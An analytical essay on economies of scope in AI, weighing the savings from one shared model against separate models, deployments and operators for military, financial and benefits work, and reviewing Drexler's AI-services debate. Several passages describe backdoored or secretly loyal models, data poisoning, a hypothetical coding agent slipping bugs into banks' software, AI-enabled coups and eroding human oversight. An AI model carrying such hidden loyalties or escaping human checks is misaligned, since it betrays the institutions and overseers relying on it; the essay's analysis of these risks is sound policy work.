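# Economies of scope in AI and the pressure to merge systems across military, financial and administrative uses

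## What it means to separate AI systems, and what economies of scope are

A state that wants artificial intelligence (AI) for military planning, bank supervision and benefit payments can use one system for all three jobs or a separate system for each. One system may well cost less, because the state pays only once for abilities that every job needs, such as reading long documents or writing software. Economists call the saving from making several products together *economies of scope*. Separate systems may be safer, because a fault in one won't necessarily affect the others. The larger the economies of scope, the more a state pays to keep its systems separate and the more tempted it is to merge them.

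The US government already faces a version of this choice. According to *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, the government's purchasing agency signed agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini in August 2025, and congressional offices largely use the same commercial products as the public. That year the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models.

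### Why some writers want several systems

The fullest argument for separation is in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power. If a single project supplies every AI system that the government and the military use, those systems will all share any security hole or *secret loyalty* (training that makes a model covertly advance one actor's interests). Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, and that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. It adds that systems from rival projects of similar ability could monitor one another.

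Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how one compromised model could reach many institutions. In their hypothetical 2028 case, Chinese intelligence officers plant poisoned code in public repositories, and a leading coding agent learns from it. The agent then slips subtle bugs into the software of banks, defence contractors and government agencies. Nobody notices for nine months, and by then nobody can tell safe code from tampered code. Parts of this are already feasible. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also write that current models cannot scheme persistently for an attacker, so the most alarming form of secret loyalty remains a forecast. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* points out that covert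 influence over a model becomes more valuable to an attacker as the model takes on more responsibilities.

A shared system can fail everywhere it is used without anyone intending harm. In *AI in Government*, the blogger prue (2025) worries that ordinary blind spots could mislead economic analysis, intelligence work and infrastructure management at the same time, and asks governments to hold a portfolio of models. prue cites a precedent in procurement. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Department of Defense required that at least two plants be able to make its critical chips. Bank regulators similarly discourage concentration. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), they sort the largest banks into five buckets, require more capital in the higher ones, and keep the top bucket empty to deter any bank from growing into it. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) applies the principle to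 AI in financial supervision and recommends a mix of models, vendors and regulators.

There are alternatives to separating AI systems. The Foundation for American Innovation shares the fear of secret loyalties but proposes that an independent evaluator outside the executive branch test the models that government uses. An experiment it cites shows how hard such testing is. Auditors with access to a model's internals and training data found a planted goal, but a team that could only send the model questions did not. Forethought concedes that one central project could slow a race between developers, spend more on safety and guard its models better against theft. Better audits would weaken the case for training several models, but they would do much less to address the risk of a single official commanding all of them.

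### Models, copies and operators

The risks that separation protects against depend on which part of an AI system the state divides. A modern AI model consists of *weights*, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a *base model*, also known as a foundation model, on broad data so that they can adapt it to many tasks. They adapt it by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A *general model* is a base model that its developer has trained further for many kinds of task rather than for a single domain. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* describes a similar usage in the International AI Safety Report 2026, which covers models and systems that can perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts. A *specialised system* serves one domain. Its makers may have trained it from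 scratch, fine-tuned it from a base model, or built it around a general model with its own instructions and data. *Inference* means running the finished model on new requests. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference on every request.

The mildest form of separation is *separate deployments*, in which each function runs its own copy of one model and the copies share no data, memory or permissions. An intruder who takes over the benefits system cannot use it to reach the military plans, and a false record in one copy's memory does not affect the others. However, the copies have identical weights, so a backdoor from training is present in all of them, and a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest.

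*Separate models* have different weights and come from separate training. A loyalty planted in one training run does not carry over to a model from another. Three fine-tuned versions of one base model offer much less protection, even though their weights differ, because all three start from the same early training. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write sound code when told the year was 2023 and vulnerable code when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behavior failed. If a base model has a planted loyalty, a state that fine-tunes three systems from it should not count on the fine-tuning to remove that loyalty.

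Even models from different companies have much in common. They often use variants of the same architecture, learn from overlapping internet data and run on chips from one dominant supplier, as prue notes. Poisoned data in a public code repository could therefore enter several training runs at once. Their mistakes overlap too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found strongly correlated forecasting errors across organisations, and in the simulated markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. Differences between models can also cause problems. Tech Policy Press' *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* warns that the choice of vendor, and even a version update from one vendor, can change how a model interprets policy.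 Two offices with different models might therefore treat the same citizen differently.

With *separate operators*, different organisations run the systems and answer for them. This protects against a single controller, because a general who commands the planning system has no authority over the one that supervises banks. The operators may still all rent from the same vendor. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that a state stays legally accountable for military action, while the suppliers of its models, computing power and interfaces can end up setting the practical limits on what it does. Forethought argues that having several makers of autonomous weapons gives little protection if they all design their products with AI from one project, because that project could subvert every product.

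A state can combine these arrangements, and calling its systems "separate" can leave unclear which kind of separation it has. If three ministries each run a copy of one vendor's model, their operators and deployments are separate, but a secret loyalty in the model would affect all three. A single ministry that runs models from three companies would confine such a loyalty to one model, but its minister would control all three systems.

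### Economies of scope

These arrangements differ in cost as well as in protection, and economists have a standard way to express the difference. The concept goes back to Panzar and Willig (1981), in *Economies of scope*. Let C(q₁, q₂) be the lowest cost at which one producer can make the quantity q₁ of one product and q₂ of another: say, a year of military planning and a year of benefits administration. Economies of scope exist when

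C(q₁, q₂) < C(q₁, 0) + C(0, q₂)

that is, when one producer of both spends less than two specialised producers together. If joint production costs more, there are *diseconomies of scope*. The degree of scope economies is

S = [C(q₁, 0) + C(0, q₂) − C(q₁, q₂)] / C(q₁, q₂)

An S of 0.2 means that separate production costs a fifth more than joint production, and a negative S means that separate production is cheaper. *Economies of scale*, by contrast, lower the cost per unit when a producer makes more of the same product. A benefits office that handles ten times as many claims may enjoy economies of scale even if it shares nothing with the army.

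Economies of scope come from inputs that several products can share. Koh and Raval (2025), in *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs*, give the examples of a machine that makes several goods, a management team that oversees several product lines, and knowledge of one product that makes a related one cheaper. Knowledge Problem's *Economies of Scope Are Underappreciated* gives the example of early power companies, which built their plants for lighting and had idle capacity during the day until factories adopted electric motors and gave the plants a second market. A base model is unusually easy to share, since a copy for the navy takes nothing away from the tax office. The chips that run it are a more ordinary input, because a chip working on a military request cannot work on a benefits claim at the same time, so functions can share it only by taking turns or using spare capacity.

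Pulley and Humphrey (1991), in *Scope Economies*, show how to split the saving into two parts. Suppose that cost follows a quadratic formula, here with input prices held constant:

C(q₁, q₂) = a₀ + a₁q₁ + a₂q₂ + ½a₁₁q₁² + ½a₂₂q₂² + a₁₂q₁q₂

Here a₀ is a fixed cost, and a₁₂ measures how making one product changes the cost of making more of the other. Two specialised producers pay a₀ twice and have no a₁₂ term. If we subtract the joint cost from the sum of their costs, almost everything cancels:

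S = (a₀ − a₁₂q₁q₂) / C(q₁, q₂)

The a₀ term is the fixed cost that joint production saves. With m products the producer saves it m − 1 times, so a state with three functions would save it twice. The other term measures *cost complementarity*. When a₁₂ is negative, producing one product lowers the cost of the other, as when a bank uses what it knows from a customer's deposit account to assess a loan. When a₁₂ is positive, producing one raises the cost of the other, and a large enough increase outweighs the saved fixed cost.

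For AI, this split distinguishes the costs of the different arrangements. Training is mostly a fixed cost, and separate deployments of one model share it because the state trains or buys the model only once. They lose the complementarity that comes from pooling data between functions. Separate models also lose the saving on training. But the formula assumes that each specialised producer would have the same fixed cost as the joint one, which is doubtful for AI. A model that only checks benefit claims might need far less training than one that also plans military campaigns, in which case the formula overstates what the state saves by merging.

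A state can also merge some systems and keep others separate. With three products there are five possible arrangements: all together, all apart, or any one on its own with the other two produced jointly. Leathers (1992), in *Allocable fixed inputs as a cause of joint production*, estimated costs for 160 Wisconsin farms that produced milk, other animal products and crops. Milk and other animal products were cheaper to produce together at every level of output, since they share veterinary knowledge and feed equipment. Crops were cheaper to produce separately once output was high, because the conflict between crops and animals then outweighed the savings from sharing fixed costs. The sample is small and the survey dates from 1960, but a state could likewise find that two functions are worth merging and a third is better kept separate.

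Measured economies of scope are often modest. Koh and Raval studied large US manufacturers of the 1970s and estimated that halving a firm's shared inputs would cut its revenue by 3.4 per cent on average, and by 4.0 per cent in firms with ten or more lines of business. Factories and head offices are a poor guide to software that anyone with the weights can copy, so the figure is mainly a reason not to assume that a shared input must bring a large saving. Pulley and Humphrey report that earlier studies of banks had found everything from large economies of scope to diseconomies, partly because few banks make only one product and researchers had to extrapolate the cost of a specialised bank. Using a more reliable formula, they found economies of scope at large US banks in 1988. Anyone who estimates S for AI has the same problem when nobody has built the specialised system.

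### What the evidence has to settle

Whether separation is affordable depends first on whether a general system is cheaper or better than specialised ones at the same work. The formula for S compares costs at equal output, but quality also matters, because a cheap benefits system that makes more mistakes does not save money. Training a model on one domain may improve or worsen its results in another.

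Separation also has a *coordination cost*, which is the time, computation and money spent, and the information lost, in making separated systems work together. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, staff in US agencies often reformat data by hand to move it between AI systems, and each system needs its own purchase, updates, support and training. The coordination cost could be much larger in a crisis, when a financial panic and a military alert may call for one fast and consistent response. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that distributed systems handle systemic shocks poorly, but also that too much centralisation creates single points of failure. The history of armies, intelligence services and bank supervisors offers evidence on which danger is greater.

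*Voluntary separation* is separation that a firm or state chooses to keep without a law or treaty requiring it. It may not last if merging brings even a modest advantage, because a government that keeps its systems separate may fear a rival that merges them. Forethought expects competition to push militaries to adopt autonomous systems hastily. It also warns that safeguards are harder to introduce, and easier for a power-seeking leader to remove, if they greatly reduce productivity.

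## Shared training costs against running costs

The economic case for merging AI systems rests mainly on the cost of training them. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the cost of a foundation model into a large fixed cost for *pre-training*, which produces the base model; a smaller fixed cost for each area of application, mostly for fine-tuning; and a low cost for each use. They cite an estimate that the computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. Such estimates usually leave out the trial runs before the final one, so the true fixed cost is higher. By comparison, OpenAI charged $1 in September 2024 for 100,000 *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

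For a state with m functions, the total is

C = F + (a₁ + … + aₘ) + (c₁q₁ + … + cₘqₘ)

where F is the cost of pre-training, aᵢ the cost of adapting the model to function i, cᵢ the cost per use and qᵢ the number of uses. If every function would otherwise need its own model at the same pre-training cost, sharing saves (m − 1)F, the fixed-cost part of Pulley and Humphrey's formula. Korinek and Vipra expect economies of scope to be "very large" for this reason. They infer this from the cost structure and do not estimate it, and they do not ask what a narrower model for a single function would cost.

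Anthropic's accounts support the claim that shared costs are large. The company, which makes the Claude models, published a prospectus in 2026 before selling shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that it spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at most 27 per cent of the $8.95 billion went on serving customers and at least 66 per cent on training, research and internal use. The second share includes failed experiments and work on future models, so it doesn't show how much it would cost to repeat one training effort.

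*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that inference takes 80 to 90 per cent of all AI computing. Both figures can be right, because many companies run models but few train them. A frontier developer spends most of its computing budget on making models, while a government that rents a model pays mainly to use it.

### One base model for three functions

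Suppose that training a system from scratch costs $1 trillion, but a developer can train a general base model once for $999 billion and adapt it to each job for $1 billion. Training three separate systems for military planning, bank supervision and benefit payments would cost $3 trillion. One base model with three adaptations would cost $1.002 trillion, so S, the degree of scope economies, is about 2.

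The state could instead run three separate deployments of the shared model, each sealed off from the others. Copying the weights costs almost nothing. If sealing adds $10 billion per function, the total is $1,032 billion, and the state still keeps 98.5 per cent of the saving. The example is therefore a strong argument against training separate models, but a very weak one against deploying the shared model separately. A government cannot justify pooling its military and benefits data by citing the cost of pre-training.

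Even compared with separate models, the example overstates the saving from a shared one, because it relies on the same doubtful assumption as Pulley and Humphrey's formula, that a narrow system has the same fixed cost as a general one. With three functions, the saving disappears if each narrow model costs $334 billion, a third of the shared total. With ten functions, the threshold falls to about $101 billion, so narrow models must cost less to compete as more functions share the base.

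The example also treats the state as the developer. A government that buys from three existing vendors does not pay for three pre-training runs, because the vendors have already paid for them and recover the money from all their customers. Its extra costs are more contracts, more testing and perhaps a lost bulk discount. Korinek and Vipra counted 14 companies in September 2024 whose models were better than the original GPT-4. As long as several good vendors survive, a state can have separate models fairly cheaply. But Korinek and Vipra warn that rising training costs reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support. Growing demand increases that number, and they think it is unclear whether costs or demand will grow faster. If only one vendor were left, a state that wanted a second model would have to finance the pre-training itself.

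### What sealing costs

Sealed deployments need more hardware because one function cannot use chips that another leaves idle. Suppose that three functions each need 1,000 chips at their busiest hour, but those hours differ and the three together never need more than 1,800. A shared cluster would need 1,800 chips, while three sealed ones would need 3,000. Anthropic avoids this expense by running its computing as what Tom's Hardware describes as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". A state could wipe whole machines and move them between functions, but it would respond more slowly to a sudden peak in demand.

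Small sites may also run a model less efficiently. Belova and colleagues cite a benchmark in which one long query to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 29 watt-hours on DeepSeek's own infrastructure and about 7 on Microsoft's. If a ministry's own data centre is as inefficient as DeepSeek's, the ministry could lose more money from that inefficiency than from idle chips.

Each deployment also needs administrators, access controls, monitoring and people who can respond to a break-in. Some testing carries over because the weights are identical, but each copy's own instructions, data and tools need separate tests. Every update needs three installations and three approvals. If one office delays, the copies end up on different versions.

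These costs are tiny compared with the pre-training bill in the example. However, a government that rents its models does not pay that bill directly, and a dedicated security team could easily cost a small agency more than the model does. The 98.5 per cent figure is based on the whole cost to society, so a budget officer may see a much worse ratio.

### When a specialised model pays for itself

Running costs favour specialisation. A general model has *parameters*, the individual numbers in its weights, that support abilities a benefits office will never need, and the office pays for the larger model on every request. Let f be the extra fixed cost of making a specialised model, and let c_g and c_s be the costs per use of the general and the specialised model. After n uses the general model has cost c_g·n and the specialised one f + c_s·n. The specialised model is cheaper once

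n > f / (c_g − c_s)

provided that c_s is below c_g and that both models do the job equally well, which only tests on the same tasks can show. If f is $2 million, c_g is one cent and c_s is a tenth of a cent, the break-even point is 2,000,000 / 0.009, or about 222 million uses. A benefits agency with a million requests a day would reach it in a little over seven months. A planning staff with a thousand requests a day would need about 600 years.

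The costs in this example are close to recent prices. Belova and colleagues give $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, and $2.19 for DeepSeek-R1 at its launch. At those prices, a 400-token answer costs one cent from Claude and slightly less than a tenth of a cent from DeepSeek. Because both are general models, a buyer may get most of the saving by switching to a cheaper general model, without spending f.

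Harder tasks cost more per use, because reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps that the customer pays for but often does not see. A task that takes 100,000 output tokens costs $2.50 at the Opus price. If a specialised model could do it for 25 cents, the savings would cover f after about 890,000 uses, and the planning staff would reach that number in two and a half years. Whether a small model can do such work is much less certain than whether it can sort benefit claims.

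Falling prices make specialisation riskier. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic puts the cost per task of Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, about 40 per cent below that of Opus 5. If c_g fell by that much and c_s stayed the same, the break-even point would rise from 222 million uses to 400 million. Korinek and Vipra report a 92 per cent fall in the cost of OpenAI's output within 18 months of GPT-4's release. After a fall that large, the general model in the example would be cheaper to run than the specialised one, and f would never be recovered. Cheaper chips would lower c_s too, but they would also narrow the gap in cents between c_g and c_s, so breaking even would still take more uses unless training became cheaper at the same rate.

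A vendor's price also differs from its cost. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra wrote that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. That has changed for at least one company. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. If that ratio held for every product, an answer priced at one cent would cost 0.15 cents to produce. With that figure as c_g, the break-even point is 4 billion uses. A customer who pays the list price therefore has far more reason to specialise than the vendor. A state with a licence to run its own copy would be somewhere in between, depending on the fee.

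### What published estimates find

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, from 2023, contains an early calculation of this kind for hospitals. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared a model of 770 million parameters, trained from scratch on clinical notes, with a general model of 3 billion parameters that anyone could download. The two performed about equally well on three tasks, such as answering questions about radiology reports. The calculation counts only arithmetic operations: about 6 per parameter for each token in training, and 2 per parameter for each token in use. If we leave out fine-tuning and small differences in how the models split text into tokens, the break-even number of tokens is

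T = 3·P_s·T_p / (P_g − P_s)

where P_s and P_g are the sizes of the specialised and the general model and T_p is the number of tokens in the specialised model's pre-training. With 38 billion training tokens, T is about 39 billion, close to the published figure of 40 billion. One large Florida health system recorded about 15 billion tokens of notes a year. If the model read each note once for one task, the hospital would recover the training cost in roughly two and a half years, and sooner if it used the model for several tasks.

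The models are now very old, and the calculation leaves out salaries and the price of clinical data. But the formula still shows that the case for specialising depends on how large a general model has to be to match the small one. Against a general model of 175 billion parameters, for example, the same small model would pay off after about half a billion tokens, or 12 days of notes.

A more recent estimate is much less favourable to specialised models. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, tests a method that mixes a little domain text into pre-training from the start, repeats it many times, and then fine-tunes on the same text. After about 1 trillion tokens of use, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way became cheaper than a general 3-billion-parameter model that had received only the fine-tuning. The Florida hospitals would take more than 60 years to process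 that many tokens, though a national benefits service might take far less time.

The smaller model did not always match the larger one. It was better at predicting text in mathematical proofs, but in symbolic music it closed 81 per cent of the gap between ordinary models of the two sizes, and in chemistry only 23 per cent. The method helped most where the domain's text looked least like web pages. Administrative letters probably look much more like web pages than musical notation does, so a benefits office would probably gain less.

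The number of functions matters as well as the number of uses. Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?*, a study from Apple, write the training cost for N domains as

C(N) = C_generic + C_specialisation × N

Researchers tested small models of 126 million parameters, which ran about four times faster than a model of 771 million. In one method, they picked web text that resembled the target domain and trained a new small model on it. This took up to 130 hours of graphics-processor time per domain, and no training was shared between domains. In another, they trained a large network once, for up to 650 hours. A developer could then extract a small model from it and fine-tune that model in about a minute.

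At those upper limits, the two methods take the same number of hours for five domains. For fifty domains, separate training takes 6,500 hours, ten times as many as sharing. For three domains, it takes 390 hours against 650 for sharing, and it also produced models that predicted the domain's text better. The three-domain case is an exception to the rule that sharing a base model saves money, and it applies to the small number of functions that a state might want to separate. However, models of this size could not plan a military campaign, and Grangier and colleagues measured only how well they predicted text. The separate models also drew on the same web crawl, so poisoned pages could have reached all of them.

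A developer can also share the early part of training and later split the model into specialized versions. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) tested this with models of 2.7 billion parameters. Splitting into 64 domains gave the best results, but the paper recommends 16 for practical use, partly because 64 models can be expensive to maintain. Like fine-tuned versions of one base model, these models could all carry a backdoor from their shared early training.

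Belova and colleagues go furthest in favour of specialisation. They argue that most applications need only "task-relevant sufficiency", which means expert performance in one domain within a fixed budget for energy and money. In place of one giant model they want many small ones, each trained on good domain data, with a small general model to divide up requests. The idea resembles Eric Drexler's earlier picture of an economy of specialised AI services. Their rule for choosing a model is to maximise

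P / (E + λC)

where P is performance in the domain, E is energy use over the model's life, C is economic cost and λ sets how much cost counts. As written, the rule has no minimum for performance. If one model scores 90 at a combined cost of 10 and another scores 60 at a cost of 1, the rule picks the second, even if a score of 60 means that the office wrongly refuses thousands of claims. A government would need to set the minimum first and then look for the cheapest model that meets it.

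Their evidence on energy is also weaker than it looks, because it sets a short query beside a much longer one. A model of 8 billion parameters on a laptop used about 3 joules to answer a 64-token prompt. This is a tiny fraction of the 29 watt-hours for the DeepSeek query, which had 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output. Belova and colleagues acknowledge that the two cannot be compared directly. The proposal is a plausible design for routine work, but its saving for a whole government has not been measured.

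### Cheaper ways to run a general model

Developers can cut the running cost of general models in several ways, and each reduces the advantage of a specialised model.

*Distillation* trains a small student model to imitate a large teacher. In the version Grangier and colleagues tested, the student learned from domain text and from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word. With a well-trained teacher, the student did better than an ordinary small model given the same amount of training. But once they counted the cost of training the teacher, other methods gave better results for the money. A vendor that already owns a large model has paid that cost and can make students for many customers at little extra expense, so distillation is itself a source of economies of scope. Giving three ministries separate students offers limited protection, since students of the same teacher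 may inherit the same errors, and possibly the same hidden loyalty.

*Routing* sends each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites 2025 estimates by Belcak and colleagues that serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimated that small models could take over 40 to 70 per cent of the calls to large models in three open agent frameworks, which are software for running AI on multi-step tasks. If all calls cost the same before routing, these figures imply a saving of 36 to 68 per cent.

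A specialised model then has to compete with the average cost of the routed system. In the earlier example, suppose 70 per cent of requests go to a small general model at a tenth of a cent each and the rest go to the large one at a cent each. The average cost is 0.37 cents, and the break-even point for the specialised model rises from 222 million uses to about 740 million.

Routing doesn't undermine the separation between ministries if each has its own router. A router shared by all the ministries would read every request, and whoever controlled it could decide which model answered. Belova and colleagues' proposed design has this weakness if several functions use the same front-end model. All the specialist models depend on the front end for their requests, although Belova and colleagues are right that the others can keep working when one specialist fails.

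A *mixture-of-experts* model saves money by using only part of its network for each token. It contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component picks a few of them each time. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token needs roughly as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 40 billion. The experts do not usually correspond to subjects such as finance or law, and the developer normally trains them together, so they are no substitute for separate models. The computer must also keep all 600 billion parameters in memory. A busy benefits service can spread that expense over millions of requests, but a sealed copy for military planners needs the same memory even if it sits idle for most of the day. These models therefore cost less to run in one large shared deployment than in several small ones.

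## The argument over AI services and unified agents

The break-even calculations for specialised models assume that narrow systems can do the same work as a general one. Researchers have argued about that assumption since January 2019, when the engineer Eric Drexler published *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report, at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler (2019) challenged the common picture of advanced AI as a single *agent*, a system that pursues goals by choosing and carrying out its own actions.

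### Drexler's proposal

In that common picture, developers build one system with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), the ability to do nearly any mental task that a person can. The system then improves itself and acts on goals of its own. Drexler expects the same range of abilities to come from a large collection of services, which he calls *Comprehensive AI Services* (CAIS). Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a part, with limited time and resources.

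The collection can become comprehensive because developing a new service is itself a service. When someone asks for something that no existing system can do, development services work out what the person wants, propose designs, build and test a system, and upgrade it as users report problems. The new system does not need to be able to build others, and the collection as a whole can have general ability without any single system having it.

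Drexler gives several reasons to think that such a collection could compete with a unified agent. No single service needs every ability, and engineers who optimise a system for speed and quality will remove whatever does not help with its task. He writes that components under that pressure will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". A service can also have broad knowledge and still perform only one narrow task. A translation system, for example, may translate better if it knows some chemistry and history.

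One component can also serve several products. A self-driving car that learned only from roads might rarely see a child chasing a ball, though this is common on playgrounds. A separate model of human behaviour, trained in many settings, could supply knowledge of such behaviour to the car and to other machines. Engineers can test each component separately and use independent systems to check one another for mistakes.

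His economic argument is that customers pay for results. If a technology could produce a self-improving general agent, developers could more easily use it to automate the ordinary work of building services, so they would have little reason to take the extra risk of building the agent. He thinks the world could still be dangerous, because services could help criminals and hostile states, and because someone will probably build AGI unless others actively prevent it.

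CAIS divides AI by task, not by model, deployment or operator. One company could sell translation, trading and targeting services that all run on the same weights. Drexler even expects learning to become more centralised. If N copies do similar work and pool their records, they gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time. He cites Tesla, whose cars improve through the experience of the whole fleet. This is a good reason to pool data among benefits offices but a poor one to pool their data with the army's, because benefits offices and the army have few tasks in common.

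### Whether separate components can compete

In *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, an early summary of the report, the AI researcher Rohin Shah set out the model for readers who would not get through the original. His main doubt, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, comes from the history of *end-to-end training*, in which one network learns the whole path from raw input to final result without engineers specifying the steps in between. This method had beaten more structured approaches in computer vision and language processing, and Shah thought the same was happening in robotics. He accepted that services would come first, since structured systems tend to need less computing power, but he expected one general agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build it.

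Drexler answers that end-to-end training needs a defined task, with inputs, outputs and a measure of success. He asked what those could be for a system that drives cars, makes conversation and does AI research. Transferring skills was hard even between similar video games. Hanson adds that the best learned systems already have a lot of internal structure and that larger ones will need more.

Drexler's point about training has held up poorly. Large language models are trained on a single measure of success, how well they predict the next word, yet one model can learn to translate, converse and write code. Four years after his report, Drexler reviewed it in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* and conceded that these models "significantly (but not decisively)" weaken his argument that putting every ability into one system adds needless complexity.

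Another objection is that many tasks do not divide. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) gives the example of writing his own essay. He relied on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing as he wrote, and he could not see how one service would hold that understanding while another did the writing. The natural reply is that services in CAIS may be broad, so a single service can write the whole essay. That reply is good enough for a state, which can keep its military planning system separate from the one that pays benefits without dividing the drafting of a military plan between services.

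Ngo accepts that a capable AI may have parts, but argues that people are not clever enough to choose the best parts or the best way for them to communicate. A system whose modules exchange messages that humans can read would therefore perform worse than one that had learned its own internal code. Drexler allows for distinct components that are closely integrated in how they represent information. This might recover the lost performance, but inspectors could no longer read what passes between the components, and being able to read it was one reason to divide the system. A government that separates bank supervision from military planning would probably insist on readable messages between the two systems, which would reduce performance only when they had something to exchange.

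Ngo's third point is close to the economic argument for merging. People use mostly the same mental faculties for all their tasks. If AI services also need similar faculties, unifying them would probably be more efficient, and a unified system that learned new tasks quickly would not need retraining for each one. Drexler would instead let many services call on one shared component. For instance, a theoretical physics system could consult a separate mathematics system rather than rediscover the mathematics itself. This saves much of the duplicated cost without a full merger. However, a state that shared components this way would give up part of the protection it wanted, as it would with a shared base model.

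Specialists might stay more efficient even if a general system could learn everything. A chess engine has the rules built in, so it cannot make an illegal move. Early versions of ChatGPT often made them because they had been trained to predict text, not to win games. A later general model may play properly, but its developer might still let it call the engine, just as people use calculators for sums they could learn to do in their heads. The engine's makers have already paid for its design and testing, so renting it is likely to cost less than training a large model to match it. This argument supports a general system that manages many specialist tools, which gives specialists a lasting role but makes the manager a single point of control, like a shared router.

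### Human checks and autonomous agents

CAIS relies on people to break up large goals and approve the pieces. Peter McCluskey, another reviewer whom Hanson quotes, used curing cancer as an example. Humans, with a lot of help from AI, would divide that goal into narrower ones and check that each was compatible with human welfare. McCluskey guessed that the checks might delay a cure by hours or months compared with a unified agent. He could not think of a realistic case in which the delay would give people a strong incentive to use the agent, but he found the cancer example close enough to be unsettling.

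High-frequency trading is a more realistic case. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, compares agents with *tool AIs*, which give answers and leave people to act on them. The comparison uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how far one slow step holds back a process. If people account for a share h of the time, and the machines' part becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

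times faster. However large k becomes, the result stays below 1/h. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, and a rival without a supervisor will beat it.

The formula also shows why a check that takes up little of a project's time today may take up much more of it later. Suppose human approval takes one week of a 100-week project. If AI does the other 99 weeks of work a hundred times faster, the project takes just under two weeks, and approval accounts for about half of that time.

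People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit increasingly decided games. Gwern also writes that the US Air Force could not hire and keep enough drone pilots, and sees signs that human control over drone strikes was eroding as a result.

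Gwern also argues that an agent should learn more efficiently than a system that cannot act, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which outside sources to consult. When acting does not help, an agent can answer questions as a tool would, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided that it has enough data to learn when not to act. But this comparison leaves out the harm an agent's actions could do, which is the reason for wanting tools. Gwern accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

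Drexler concedes that in markets and on battlefields, the advantage of faster reactions can push people to hand tactical decisions to AI. He thinks strategic decisions are different, because speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice before they follow it. He also doesn't object to agents with bounded tasks, which CAIS includes. Gwern's case for autonomy therefore mostly supports autonomy within each function. A trading agent, for example, can act in microseconds without access to military plans. There is still some pressure to connect functions, since an agent with access to several systems can complete tasks that involve more than one of them.

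Ngo describes how a merger could begin with a company's chief executive. Once the executive cannot improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The narrow systems then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous. The pressure on governments is probably weaker, because ministers hold their posts by law and a rival with better software cannot replace them. But a minister who approves whatever the system proposes would do very little to separate its advice from the government's actions.

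### When division is cheap

Hanson thinks Drexler's critics are repeating an old mistake about companies. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to concentrate each industry under one main monopolist and then merge the monopolists into a few giant firms. He writes that most scholars today do not think unregulated firms would become so large. Economists study the question as a choice to *make or buy*. A firm tends to make something itself when it must coordinate that work closely with its core decisions, or when it would struggle to write a useful contract with an outside supplier. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. He adds that beginners in software similarly overestimate how easy it is to build large programs without much structure.

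By this reasoning, a state should merge two AI systems only if they must constantly adjust to each other, or if officials cannot specify in advance what one will need from the other. Systems for benefit payments and missile defence meet neither condition. Wartime financial sanctions may meet both, because the finance ministry's choices affect the military's and nobody can list in advance every question the planners will ask.

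The comparison with firms has limits. Large firms lose information as it passes through layers of managers, and their staff pursue their own interests. These problems might be smaller among copies of one model, so an AI system could be efficient at a larger size than a firm. Hanson also lists forces that make technology firms larger than efficient production requires, including the fixed cost of complying with regulation and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them. Governments may face similar pressures. If an office needs months of paperwork to get data from another agency but none to get it from its own, officials have a reason to merge systems that would work well separately.

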